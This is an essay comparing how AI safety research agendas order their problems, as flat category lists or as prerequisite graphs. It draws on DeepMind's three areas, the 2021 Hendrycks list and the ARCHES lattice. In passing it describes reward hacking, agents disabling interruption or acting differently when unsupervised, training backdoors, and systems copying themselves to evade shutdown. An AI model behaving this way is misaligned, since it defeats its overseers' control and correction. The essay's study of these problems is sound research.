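# Category Lists and Prerequisite Graphs in AI Safety Research Agendas

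## What a research agenda says about the order of problems

A research agenda is a document that sets out the problems its authors think a field should work on. AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, has many such agendas. The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, has a wiki page called *Research Agendas* that collects more than a hundred posts. Its editors include both the work that groups already do and the work they would like others to take up, and they say that agendas encourage "discussion of priorities".

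Newcomers read agendas to learn a field. Dafoe wrote *AI Governance* to "introduce and orient researchers" to the field's important problems. Funders write agendas to tell applicants what they will pay for. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* sets the scope for its 2026 grants. Laboratories and institutes use agendas to organise their own work and to recruit. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists hiring priorities alongside research directions, and the institute hopes the document will spur other research bodies to act and attract money and collaborators.

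Readers of a research agenda can waste time or money if they get the order of problems wrong. A doctoral student may spend three years on a question that nobody can answer until another is solved. A funder may pay for four projects at once when three of them depend on the results of the fourth, or may spread grants over a decade when every project could have started in the first year.

### Lists and graphs

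A category list, or flat taxonomy, divides problems into groups without ordering the groups. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international agenda, has this form, with one chapter on assessing risk and another on developing trustworthy systems. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, is also a category list, with headings such as value learning (teaching models human goals) and scalable oversight (supervising models whose work people cannot easily check).

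The order of the headings in such a list carries little information. In September 2018 the AI company DeepMind opened a safety research blog (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). In the first post, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists the same categories in a different order: robustness, assurance and specification.

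A prerequisite graph is a set of problems joined by arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that progress on A helps with B. As in a category list, the order in which the problems are written doesn't matter, but reversing an arrow changes the claim about which problem helps with the other.

An author who draws no arrows between problems leaves their order unstated but does not deny that one exists. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sorts machine-learning safety into four problems and concludes that all four are "interconnected and interdependent", though its format does not show the dependencies. Schmidt Sciences numbers its sections and explains their order in the text. The first set of questions covers what misalignment is and how much of it exists. The next set opens with the remark that describing failures is "necessary but insufficient", and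 that effective intervention requires understanding why models generalise as they do.

Prerequisite graphs also leave out information, because a missing arrow may mean either that someone considered two problems and decided that neither affects the other, or that nobody considered the pair.

### What a line between two problems can mean

A line between problems A and B can mean at least four things, and whoever draws it has to decide which. A useful test is to ask what would happen to B if researchers solved A tomorrow.

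| Relation | What happens to B once researchers solve A | Order it imposes |
|---|---|---|
| A is part of B | Some of B is finished | None: work on A is already work on B |
| A shares a subject with B | Perhaps nothing | None: the relation has no direction |
| A helps B | B becomes easier, though it was solvable before | A reason to start with A |
| B requires A | A barrier to B falls that nothing else could remove | A strictly before B |

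An arrow of help is a *helping arrow* and an arrow of requirement is a *requiring arrow*.

Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, a map of the field that Richard Mallah wrote as input for a conference in January 2017, contains all four relations. Mallah nests headings to show that one topic is part of another, as when he puts interruptibility under corrigibility, the property that lets operators correct a system or switch it off. His entry on the theory of counterfactuals (what would have followed had an agent acted differently) ends with "Also see relevant sections" and ten titles, which shows only that the subjects are related. Elsewhere he describes one topic as helping another, noting that progress on logical uncertainty would be "useful" for it. He also describes some topics as requirements for others. He calls avoiding reward hacking, in which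 a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, "a crucial prerequisite to goal stability", and goal stability is in turn a prerequisite for corrigibility.

Those two requirements do not follow the chapter order. Mallah covers goal stability in chapter 2, reward hacking in chapter 4 and corrigibility in chapter 6, so a student who read the chapters in order would reach goal stability two chapters before reward hacking, which it depends on.

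When a figure links problems with unlabelled lines, readers have to look in the text for the differences between the links. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) includes a figure that links problems across the agendas of several organisations, and its caption calls the links "connections". Readers learn only from the text that negative side effects are one of the "subproblems of value specification", and so part of the task of giving a system the right goal, while corrigibility is only "connected" to safe interruptibility.

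Help and requirement are the easiest relations to confuse because both have a direction. Critch and Krueger (2020) use both in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They expect research on comprehending AI systems to "benefit but not subsume" research on instructing them, which is a claim about help. A few pages later, they make a much stronger claim, about requirement, when they write that the problem of aligning AI may be viewed as the "first and simplest prerequisite" for safely bringing highly intelligent systems into society.

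If problem C requires B and B requires A, then C requires A. But if A only helps with B and B only helps with C, A may not help with C, because C may use only the part of B that A doesn't help with. Two problems can also help each other, as theory and experiment often do, but if each requires the other to be solved first, neither will be solved.

One remedy is to label every link. In the interactive version of Mallah's map, Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Research Landscape*, moving the mouse over a link shows an explanation of it. This takes a great deal of work, and few other maps seem to do it. A respondent to the forum question *Updates on FLI's Value Aligment Map*, whom Mallah had contacted about the next version, knew of no other map as comprehensive.

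### Partial orders, cycles and lattices

These diagrams rely on a simple mathematical idea, the partial order. A relation such as "comes before" is a partial order if nothing comes before itself and if, whenever A comes before B and B before C, A also comes before C. It is "partial" because some pairs may have no order. *Learning Sequences* (2008) applies the idea to computer-based teaching. Its diagrams use arrows for prerequisites between concepts and omit any arrow that the others imply. On Mallah's account, arrows from reward hacking to goal stability and from goal stability to corrigibility would make a third arrow, from reward hacking to corrigibility, redundant.

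A cycle is a chain of arrows that returns to its start, so no problem in it can come strictly first. Computer scientists call a directed graph without cycles a directed acyclic graph. Such a graph is not necessarily a research plan. The AI Security Institute, for example, uses one to break dangerous capabilities, those that could lead people to lose control of a system, into sub-capabilities that it can test. The arrows in that graph do not show the order in which safety research should be done.

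A lattice, as Critch and Krueger use the word for their diagram, is a partly ordered grid: some positions come before others and some pairs have no order. (Mathematicians ask for more. Any two positions must have a single nearest position that follows both and a single nearest one that precedes both. A rectangular grid passes that test.)

An invented case shows what arrows do to a plan. Suppose a laboratory wants many robots to work safely in one warehouse and splits the job into four problems:

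- A: make one robot safe in simulation
- B: make many robots safe in simulation
- C: make one robot safe in a real warehouse
- D: make many robots safe in a real warehouse

These form a small lattice, with the number of robots along one side and the setting along the other. A comes first and D comes last. B and C have no order between them, because each is further along than the other on one of the two sides.

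If the laboratory has only the list, it can take the four problems in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. A requiring arrow from A to B cuts this to 12, because A comes before B in half of them. Adding an arrow from A to C leaves 8. An arrow from B to D leaves 3, and one from C to D leaves 2, namely A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D. If the simulator is useless until someone has data from a full warehouse, an arrow also runs from D back to A, and no order satisfies all the arrows.

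With helping arrows, all 24 orders remain possible. Two of them use all the available help, and the other 22 may take more work. The arrow from D back to A is also workable, because the laboratory can build a crude simulator, run the warehouse with people standing by, improve the simulator with what it learned, and repeat. Even a cycle of requiring arrows sometimes disappears on inspection, because A turns out to be two problems, a rough simulator that has no prerequisites and an accurate one that requires D. Whether a cycle makes the problems impossible to order therefore depends on what its arrows mean and how finely the agenda divides the problems.

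The arrows also determine how many people can work at once. If the laboratory has four teams and the problems have no dependencies, all four teams can start immediately. Under the requiring arrows, only the team on A can finish anything at first. B and C follow in parallel and D comes last, so the work takes three rounds regardless of budget. A funder who mistakes helping arrows for requiring arrows will keep three teams idle unnecessarily. One who makes the opposite mistake will pay three teams while they wait for the results they need.

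### More than one route to a goal

When two plain "requires" arrows point at problem B, they mean that solving B requires solving both of the problems they come from, but often solving either one would be enough.

Suppose the earlier arrows no longer apply and the laboratory can tackle B, many robots in simulation, once it has experience with a single robot in either the simulator (A) or the warehouse (C). This rules out only the orders in which B comes before both A and C, which are a third of the 24, so 16 remain. No choice of arrows into B allows exactly 16 orders. Arrows from both A and C allow 8, an arrow from one of them allows 12, and no arrows allow all 24.

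Drawing more arrows will not help. *Learning Sequences* states that when plain arrows give the prerequisites, the overlap between any two possible states of knowledge must also be a possible state. Here, one laboratory could have solved only A and B, and another only C and B. Their overlap is B alone, which the "or" rule excludes.

*Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (2015) describes a structure called a surmise system that can represent such cases. It replaces the arrows into each item with a collection of sufficient sets, and a student can master the item through any one of them. B's collection would have two sets, one containing A and the other containing C.

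The omission matters because the field has not settled on its methods. Mallah's introduction relays the advice to keep a portfolio of approaches because teams work under very different assumptions. The approaches in such a portfolio are largely alternatives, so they need not all succeed. A diagram that presents them as joint requirements makes every approach look indispensable, while one that shows only a single alternative makes a whole programme appear to depend on a result it could do without.

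### The documents and the disputes

Three documents best show how the two formats differ. DeepMind's September 2018 list has three areas: specification (stating the right purpose), robustness (withstanding disturbance) and assurance (monitoring and controlling a system in operation). The 2021 list by Hendrycks and colleagues has four areas, which are robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. In ARCHES (June 2020), Critch and Krueger assign 29 research directions to positions in a lattice and expect discoveries at earlier positions to benefit research at later ones.

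It is open to dispute whether the lists omit prerequisites that a reader needs, whether the arrows in ARCHES agree with the text around them, how far experiments support the dependencies that authors assume in either format, and how each format affects priorities. Critch and Krueger write that they do not argue for "any particular prioritization" among their directions, but a funder with a limited budget may still start with whichever comes first in the diagram.

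## The case for sorting safety problems into categories

### DeepMind's three areas

Specification, the first of DeepMind's three areas, is the problem of telling a machine what one wants. In their 2018 post, Ortega and Maini distinguish three descriptions of a system's purpose. The *ideal specification* is a complete description of a system that does exactly what its operators want, but in practice nobody can write it down. The *design specification* is what designers use instead to build the system, such as a reward function, which awards a learning system points for what it does. The *revealed specification* is the description that best fits the system's actual behaviour.

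A specification problem is a gap between the ideal and the revealed specification. Designers may write down the wrong thing, or the system may learn something other than what they wrote. CSET's policy brief *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning* uses the same three levels and gives language models as one example. Designers want sensible answers to any prompt, but they train the model to predict the next word, which the brief describes as "a powerful, though far from perfect, proxy". Because questions often come in lists, a model that responded to a question with five more questions could be an excellent predictor and still be useless to the person who asked.

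A robust system has to withstand disturbances such as an attacker's input or a world that no longer resembles the training data. Ortega and Maini define robustness to include both preventing failures under such conditions and recovering from them. Assurance applies both before a system goes into operation and while it runs.

ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, the programme of a workshop at a large machine-learning conference, lists research topics under each area.

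| Area | Purpose | Workshop topics |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Define what the system is for | Reward hacking, side effects, fairness |
| Robustness | Withstand disturbance | Adaptation to change, verification, worst-case performance, safe exploration |
| Assurance | Monitor, understand and control the system | Interpretability, monitoring, privacy, interruptibility |

Fairness belongs in the specification category because a system can learn historical prejudices from its data that no designer wanted. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without making a catastrophic error. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, belongs in the assurance category because it could show whether a system works as intended even when nobody has formally stated the intention.

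### The gridworld test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an earlier DeepMind paper that Ortega also co-wrote, defines the first two areas more sharply. It introduces a set of tiny test environments for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect reward. Shared datasets had sped up research on image recognition, but safety research had no comprehensive equivalent. Each environment is a grid of at most ten cells by ten. The agent moves one cell at a time, usually loses a point per step and often earns 50 points for reaching a goal.

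Every environment has two scoring rules. The agent sees the reward function, R. The experimenters keep a second rule, the performance function R*, which measures what they really want, including safety. The relation between the two decides the category:

- If R = R*, the problem is one of robustness. The agent has the right goal, and something in the environment makes it hard to pursue.
- If R ≠ R*, the problem is one of specification. An agent can score well on the reward it sees and badly on what the experimenters want.

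This test sorts eight problems into two groups of four.

| Problem | Area | What happens in the gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | Specification | One cell stops the agent half the time, and a button disables the interruption |
| Side effects | Specification | The shorter route pushes a box to where the agent cannot move it back |
| Absent supervisor | Specification | A shortcut costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present |
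| Reward gaming | Specification | A boat earns points by going back and forth over one tile instead of round the track |
| Self-modification | Robustness | A flask of whisky earns 5 points and makes most later moves random |
| Distributional shift | Robustness | A bridge over lava moves by one cell between training and testing |
| Adversaries | Robustness | A friend, a foe or chance decides which of two boxes holds the reward |
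| Safe exploration | Robustness | A robot must cross an island without touching water, even while it is learning |

The absent supervisor shows how the test works. The hidden measure subtracts 30 points every time the agent takes the shortcut, whether or not the supervisor is watching. If the shortcut saves four steps, an unwatched agent that takes it gains 4 points of visible reward but loses 26 on the hidden measure. If the supervisor never left, the visible reward and the hidden measure would agree, and the specification problem would disappear even though the grid would look the same.

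Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. They used 20 random starting points and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C's training tended to be unstable. With some tuning, both algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well. But they did poorly on the hidden measure in the specification environments and had difficulty reaching the best possible score in the robustness environments.

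The first failure was expected, because neither algorithm had a way to handle a reward that differed from what the experimenters wanted. Leike and colleagues accept that it may seem unfair to judge an agent by a rule it cannot see, but argue that safety-critical systems are likely to face the same situation and that some algorithms can find the right behaviour anyway.

Separating robustness problems from specification problems is useful because they need different remedies. When an agent gets better at earning its reward, it also gets closer to what people want if the problem is one of robustness, but it can get better at exploiting the mistake in the reward if the problem is one of specification.

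### Problems that change category

The two-way split excluded some important work. Leike and colleagues left out interpretability, formal verification, scalable oversight and multi-agent problems because these were harder to express as gridworlds. Interpretability also does not fit the test itself, which compares two scoring rules and does not cover how people inspect a system. The 2018 post put interpretability in its third area, assurance.

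Interruptibility also changed category. The gridworlds paper treats it as a specification problem, because an agent that values only its visible reward has a reason to disable the interruption. The workshop's list places it under assurance, as part of keeping control of a running system. Both placements are reasonable, since the first is based on the cause of the problem and the second on what operators need.

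Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, is harder to classify. DeepMind (2022) stresses that this can happen even when the training specification is correct. It is therefore a robustness problem by the gridworld test, but a specification problem under Ortega and Maini's definition, because the system's behaviour reveals a goal that its designers did not want. Hendrycks and colleagues put a similar failure under robustness, giving the example of a digital assistant that knows how to book flights with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination.

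The boundaries between the areas are therefore partly conventional. This does limited harm to a category list, since its main purpose is to include each problem somewhere. A student looking for work on interruptibility can find it under either heading. The boundaries matter more when counting papers to see which area is short of researchers, because the totals depend on how the areas are defined.

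### The four problems of 2021

Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt wrote for machine-learning researchers. They define safety research as machine-learning research that makes adopting the technology more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme events. An appendix divides their four problems into twelve smaller ones.

| Problem | Aim | Smaller problems |
|---|---|---|
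| Robustness | Withstand hazards | Black swans and tail risks; adversarial robustness |
| Monitoring | Identify hazards | Anomaly detection; representative outputs; hidden model functionality |
| Alignment | Steer models | Value learning; translating values into action; proxy gaming; value clarification; unintended consequences |
| Systemic safety | Reduce hazards in deployment | Machine learning for cybersecurity; informed decision making |

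A black swan is a rare event with a very large effect. One of the paper's examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to market aberrations and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. Even stop signs have a long tail of unusual cases. A sign may be tilted, half hidden or printed on the side of a bus, and sometimes a driver should ignore it. Adversarial robustness deals with deliberate attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues want researchers to study more than the standard laboratory attack, which changes an image too slightly for people to notice, because someone disguising malicious software doesn't need to keep the change small.

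Monitoring includes anomaly detectors, which warn operators of unfamiliar inputs or new kinds of misuse. It also includes work on representative outputs, which give people an accurate idea of a model's knowledge. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Honesty also belongs here, since an operator cannot rely on a model whose statements contradict its beliefs. Hidden functionality includes backdoors, which an attacker plants during training. For example, a face-recognition system at the door of a building might work normally except that it lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.

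Alignment takes up the most space and includes five problems. Value learning means building better approximations of things like wellbeing, which are hard to define and measure. Even a good approximation may be hard to turn into action, partly because short-term and long-term wellbeing often conflict. Proxy gaming includes reward hacking, but people do it too. In one story from the paper, a governor of Delhi paid for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them. Value clarification concerns how values themselves change as people confront new moral questions. The fifth problem is unintended harm, such as when a platform uses clicks to measure enjoyment and ends up addicting its users.

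Systemic safety uses machine learning to improve the setting in which people run AI systems. A well-aligned model is still dangerous if an attacker can take over the computer it runs on, or if the officials who direct it make rash decisions in a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest tools that detect intruders and repair insecure code, as well as forecasting systems for political leaders. To test a forecasting system, researchers could give it only data from before a major historical event and see whether it predicts the event.

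The four problems partly overlap with DeepMind's three areas. Robustness appears in both lists, monitoring covers much of assurance, and alignment covers much of specification. Systemic safety has no direct counterpart because DeepMind's areas describe a system and its operators, while the 2021 list also includes the software and institutions around them.

### New names and definitions

The first version of the paper, from September 2021, called the fourth problem "External Safety". The following month, Hendrycks (2021), in *Unsolved ML safety problems*, previewed only robustness, monitoring and alignment. A later version of the paper calls the fourth problem "Systemic Safety" and describes the aim as reducing deployment hazards. The newer name suits the contents better because the software that runs a model is outside the model but is part of the system that has to be safe.

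The description of alignment also changed. In both the October preview and the later version of the paper with the new name, alignment meant "steering ML systems". Hendrycks and a co-author then wrote a series of posts on what they called pragmatic AI safety, in which they described alignment as reducing "inherent model hazards", which arise when a model pursues the wrong goals. They defined robustness as reducing vulnerability to hazards from other sources, and monitoring as reducing exposure to hazards.

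These definitions come from risk analysis. An appendix to the 2021 paper treats risk as a product:

risk = prevalence of the hazard × exposure to it × harm it does

The appendix illustrates this with a wet floor. A fan dries the floor, making the hazard less common, which corresponds to systemic safety. A warning sign keeps people away, which corresponds to monitoring. Young adults' sturdier bodies make them less likely than elderly people to be seriously injured if they slip, which corresponds to robustness. Alignment, like systemic safety, acts on the hazard itself, but does so by making the model less hazardous.

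The formula gives the list a rationale that a collection of interesting topics would lack. If risk is the product of these factors, there are only a few broad ways to reduce it, and working on each of the four problems is one of them. The twelve smaller problems may not be complete, and Hendrycks and colleagues call their list "non-exhaustive", but a reader can use the formula to place a problem they left out.

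### Wide coverage

The best argument for a category list is that it makes people look at problems they would otherwise neglect. A good example from the gridworlds involves two families of learning algorithm. An off-policy algorithm learns which actions would be best if it could always follow its own plan, while an on-policy algorithm learns from what happens when it acts, including its own mistakes.

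Off-policy algorithms do well on interruptibility if an interruption works by overriding the agent's action, because they learn neither to seek nor to avoid the override. On-policy algorithms lack this property, although a simple modification sometimes provides it. On-policy algorithms do better in the whisky environment, because they learn that drinking leads to poor results. Off-policy algorithms evaluate drinking as if the agent would then walk straight to the gold, even though it will mostly stumble about at random.

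A laboratory that tested only for interruptibility would choose the off-policy algorithm, and one that tested only for self-modification would choose the on-policy algorithm. A laboratory working from a list that included both problems would test for both and find the conflict, even without knowing beforehand how they are related.

The appendix by Hendrycks and colleagues allows a similar check on their list. For each of the twelve smaller problems, they mark which of four kinds of risk the work would directly reduce: risks to individual machine-learning systems, to the organisations that operate them, to society's institutions, and to all three in the future. All twelve are marked for future risks, but only five for institutional risks, and those five all belong to alignment or systemic safety. By this marking, a programme limited to robustness and monitoring would not directly reduce institutional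 risks.

These marks are judgements, not experimental results, and the paper describes them as a snapshot of the present. But such a table takes little work to make and is easy to dispute. Someone who thinks adversarial robustness protects institutions today can add a mark without redesigning the agenda.

### A vocabulary for people with different aims

In the passage that Vika quoted when announcing the blog, Ortega and Maini claim only that their three areas cover "a sufficiently wide spectrum to provide a useful categorisation", and they say they expect their views to change.

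The terms spread quickly. In November 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind agenda for training systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, used one of them to explain its first assumption. It assumes that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough, meaning that the system can learn to avoid various "specification problems". This is weak evidence of wider appeal, since the agenda came from the same company as the terms.

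A message sent that month to a mailing list for system-safety engineers is better evidence. Another member had compared AI to the monkey's paw, the charm in a horror story that grants wishes in ways the owner regrets. Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, replied that DeepMind called this the difference between the "revealed" and "ideal" specifications. He added that the problem was not restricted to machine learning, or even to software. Engineers who had spent their careers on other machines could recognise the problem and now shared a term for it with AI researchers.

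CSET later used the three categories to explain the field to policymakers, which it could do without endorsing anyone's research plan. It also noted what the categories left out, such as how to fit AI systems into existing networks and how to train their operators. The ICLR workshop's organisers used the areas to bring together people from reinforcement learning, formal verification, fairness and security, some concerned with present systems and others with much more advanced ones. These groups could agree that a topic belonged under robustness even if they disagreed about the final goal.

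### Entry points for outsiders

Hendrycks later explained that the 2021 paper was shaped by its academic audience. He and his co-author thought that much of that audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk", the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. The later post covers many of the same problems and explains how each bears on that risk.

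A list suits such an audience because each entry can stand alone. The 2021 paper gives a motivation for each problem, then research directions that people can start or continue within a few years. A specialist in anomaly detection can read three paragraphs, learn that existing detectors cannot reliably recognise random noise as unusual, and begin work without accepting a forecast about superintelligence or reading the section on alignment.

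This is harder with a prerequisite graph. A reader who sees an arrow from anomaly detection to some final goal may ask why that goal matters and whether the path leads there. Those are good questions, but a researcher who rejects the goal may also reject work on anomaly detection, even if it is worth doing for other reasons.

The drawback is that newcomers drawn to a category may work on the version of a problem that best suits their own field rather than the part that matters most for safety. In the later post, Hendrycks and his co-author report the criticism that most research on adversarial robustness uses particular kinds of image changes and neglects unforeseen attacks and large distortions. The 2021 paper had already warned against focusing too much on any one simplification.

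### Work in parallel

The formula for risk also supports starting on several problems at once. Suppose one team halves the prevalence of a hazard, another halves people's exposure to it, and a third halves the harm it does. The risk falls to ½ × ½ × ½, or one eighth of its original level. The teams can finish in any order, because the order of multiplication does not change the result. Each team halves the remaining risk even if the other two fail.

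Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the idea with the Swiss cheese model from accident research. Each layer of protection has holes, like a slice of cheese, and a hazard causes harm only if it passes through a hole in every layer. If four layers each let through 20% of hazards, and their failures are independent, then 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 of hazards, or 16 in 10,000, get through all four. With three layers, 80 in 10,000 do.

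Both calculations assume that work on one layer leaves the others unchanged, and that the layers do not all fail for the same reason. If one attack can pass through every layer, the true figure could be as high as 20%. The paper calls its picture "highly simplified". But when problems come close to meeting both assumptions, an unordered list accurately describes how they combine.

Time is another reason to start on all the safety problems at once. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate from a report for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety come early in its development. They also argue that solutions need time before people can trust them. Alfred Kempe's nineteenth-century proof of the four colour theorem, which concerns how many colours a map needs, went unchallenged for years before someone found the flaw. If researchers tackled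 safety problems one after another, they would have the least time to find mistakes in the last solution.

### Room to change the plan

A list is also easy to revise, because adding a problem only requires deciding which heading it goes under. Anyone drawing a full prerequisite graph of twelve problems has to consider 12 × 11 = 132 possible arrows from one problem to another, and a thirteenth problem adds 24 more.

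Hendrycks used this freedom. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) treats honesty as part of monitoring, because honest outputs help people supervise a model. The later post puts honesty under alignment, beside a new entry on making models averse to gaining more power than they need. The post also has a separate entry for transparency, the effort to make a model's inner workings understandable, which was not one of the twelve problems in 2021. The 2021 paper anticipated such changes, noting that the field had already discarded some problems and discovered others, and that "no individual knows what lies ahead".

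The case for leaving the order out is stronger when a field is young and weakens as evidence accumulates. If researchers do not yet know which methods will work, a detailed order may mostly reflect its author's guesses, and readers may give those guesses too much weight because they appear in a diagram.

### DeepMind's 2025 approach

In April 2025 DeepMind published a much longer paper on technical safety for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at or above human level. Its categories are four types of risk. Misuse occurs when a person uses a system to do harm. Misalignment occurs when a system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. Mistakes are harms that the system did not foresee, and structural risks arise from the interaction of many people and systems when no single one is at fault. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

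DeepMind proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to build an aligned model, using robust training and amplified oversight (AI helping people judge the work of other AI). The second is to monitor the model and limit its access. This is meant to reduce harm even if the first defence has failed, so it does not require a solution to the first.

The workshop's version of the 2018 areas listed interpretability as one of several topics under assurance. In 2025, DeepMind instead grouped it with methods for estimating a model's uncertainty and safer ways of designing systems, as work that can make the main defences more effective. In a prerequisite graph, this would be a helping arrow rather than a requiring arrow, because DeepMind presents these techniques as improvements to defences that could operate without them.

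## The case for drawing which problem serves which

Drawing every dependency among the 29 research directions in ARCHES would mean considering 29 × 28 = 812 possible arrows. Critch and Krueger call tracking how progress in one area flows into another "daunting", and they avoided most of that work by placing the directions on two scales and drawing arrows between positions on each scale. The whole diagram follows from six judgements about order.

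Both scales describe *delegation*, in which people hand tasks to AI systems. Critch and Krueger prefer this word to "alignment" because it still makes sense when many people are involved. Alignment has a fairly clear meaning for one system and one person, but a much less clear one when five people with different aims share a system. Those five people are still delegating a task to it.

### From one person and one system to many

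The delegation scale counts the people first and then the systems:

- *Single/single*: one person delegates to one AI system.
- *Single/multi*: one person delegates to several systems.
- *Multi/single*: several people delegate to one system.
- *Multi/multi*: several people delegate to several systems.

An organisation counts as one person if its members are united enough for a system to treat it that way.

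Critch and Krueger expect single/single research to improve understanding of both single/multi and multi/single delegation, and research on those two to improve understanding of multi/multi delegation. This gives four arrows. No arrow joins single/multi and multi/single, because the first adds systems and the second adds people.

They also expect the world to move along this scale whether or not research keeps up, a claim they call the "multiplicity thesis". Suppose a small team builds a powerful AI system for its own use. Outsiders will want some control over it, and the team may disagree about how to use it because they never settled the question while success seemed unlikely. The team can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups that have seen what the system can do will try to build their own. Soon after someone learns to delegate to one system, there may be many systems with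 many owners.

### From understanding a system to stopping it

The other scale covers three human abilities. *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is the ability to tell the system what it should do. *Control* is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for example by shutting the system down or repairing it.

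Critch and Krueger compare this to a chief executive, Alice, who gives work to an employee, Bob. Alice needs to know roughly what Bob can do and to explain the work in a way he understands. She also needs a way to stop him if he behaves erratically, such as cancelling his access to the company's computers. Critch and Krueger treat unplugging a machine as control, though it could be called an instruction, because it overrides all other instructions.

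One arrow runs from comprehension to instruction and another from instruction to control. Each arrow means that progress on one problem helps with the next. For example, a person who can see how a system interprets a request can more easily write a better one, but still has to decide what to ask for.

### Twelve cells and twenty arrows

Four forms of delegation and three abilities make 12 cells. The four delegation arrows appear once for each ability, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 arrows. The two ability arrows appear once for each form of delegation, which gives 4 × 2 = 8. The lattice therefore has 20 immediate arrows.

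A reader can follow these arrows from single/single comprehension to every other cell, and from every other cell to multi/multi control. Of the 66 possible pairs of cells, 42 have an order, 20 through one arrow and 22 through a chain of arrows. The other 24 pairs have no order. For example, single/single control is ahead of multi/multi comprehension on abilities but behind it on delegation.

Critch and Krueger place their directions as follows.

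| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 1 Transparency and explainability; 2 Calibrated confidence reports; 3 Formal verification; 4 AI-assisted deliberation; 5 Predictive models of bounded rationality | 6 Preference learning; 7 Human belief inference; 8 Human cognitive models | 9 Shutdown and handoff methods; 10 Corrigibility; 11 Deference to humans; 12 Models of open-source equilibria |
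| Single/multi | 13 Rigorous coordination models; 14 Interpretable machine language; 15 Relationship taxonomy and detection; 16 Interpretable hierarchical reporting | 17 Hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning; 18 Purpose inheritance; 19 Human-compatible ethics learning; 20 Self-indication uncertainty | None |
| Multi/single | 21 Privacy for operating committees | 22 Modelling committee deliberation; 23 Moderating belief disagreements; 24 Resolving planning disagreements | 25 Shareable execution control |
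| Multi/multi | 26 Capacity oversight criteria | 27 Social contract learning | 28 Reimplementation security; 29 Human-compatible equilibria |

The control column shows how a problem changes along the delegation scale. With one person and one system, researchers have to find a safe way to switch the system off or hand its task to someone else. With several people, they also have to decide who may give the order. A committee might require everyone's consent or let any member stop the system alone. With several people and several systems, one owner may alter a copy to ignore the safety rules that the others rely on. Reimplementation security (direction 28) aims to prevent this.

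### Where a direction goes

Many directions would be useful in more than one cell. Critch and Krueger put each of these in the earliest relevant cell and leave readers to infer its later uses from the arrows.

Transparency, for example, appears only once, under single/single comprehension, because a tool that helps one person understand a system can easily help fifty. The only direction left under multi/single comprehension is how a committee can discuss a system in private. A member who suspects the system is dangerous may be reluctant to propose shutting it down if the system could learn of the proposal and make the shutdown harder.

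Because of this rule, the number of directions in a cell does not show how much research would help there. Only two directions are listed under multi/multi control, but every other cell leads to it, so all 29 directions may be useful for it.

The rule keeps the agenda short, but it assumes that if solving one problem helps with a second, and solving the second helps with a third, then solving the first also helps with the third. Arrows that mean only "helps with" don't guarantee this. The rule is also ambiguous when a direction would help with both single/multi and multi/single delegation but not with single/single, because the direction then has two earliest cells and an author would have to pick one.

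### The empty cell

Critch and Krueger describe problems in single/multi control but offer no research directions for it. A shutdown method may be safe to use on any one system but unsafe to use on all of them at once, just as a hospital can manage if one doctor is off sick but not if every doctor is. A shutdown may also reach only some of the systems, and the rest may become dangerous by carrying on as usual, just as a routine takeoff becomes extremely dangerous if all the air traffic controllers are on strike. It is not even clear what it means to shut down a system that can first send a copy of its code to another one.

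Engineers already shut down faulty machines in computer networks, but the methods Critch and Krueger found mostly rely on fixed rules rather than learned behaviour. Most also appear in patents, which contain little that would help a researcher. Critch and Krueger leave finding better methods to "the reader and future researchers".

Any table with two scales can reveal an empty cell, but the arrows also show what the gap affects. Five cells come before the empty one, single/multi control, and they contain 20 of the 29 directions, so much of the agenda should help to fill it. Multi/multi control comes after it, so researchers working on that problem may be missing help from the work that would fill the gap.

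The delegation scale also exposed a gap in other people's agendas. Critch and Krueger compared ARCHES with five earlier technical agendas, published between 2014 and 2018, and judged that four of them did not directly address systems that serve several people. The exception, an agenda from 2015, touched on the subject in its section on law and ethics. Each agenda may look complete to someone thinking about one user and one machine.

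### When helpful research does harm

The arrows in ARCHES stand for what Critch and Krueger call "discovery flow-through", meaning that research in one area benefits research in another. They do not imply that the results of early research are safe to use.

Suppose a company makes a breakthrough in single/single delegation, so that its AI assistant reliably does what its owner wants. This gives researchers who study groups of assistants a dependable component to work with. But when the company sells the assistant to thousands of customers, it immediately creates a multi/multi situation. Its engineers tested the assistant with one person and one system at a time, so they tested none of the possible pairs of assistants, which number 45 for ten assistants and 4,950 for a hundred. Assistants that serve rival owners may interfere with one another in ways these tests could not reveal.

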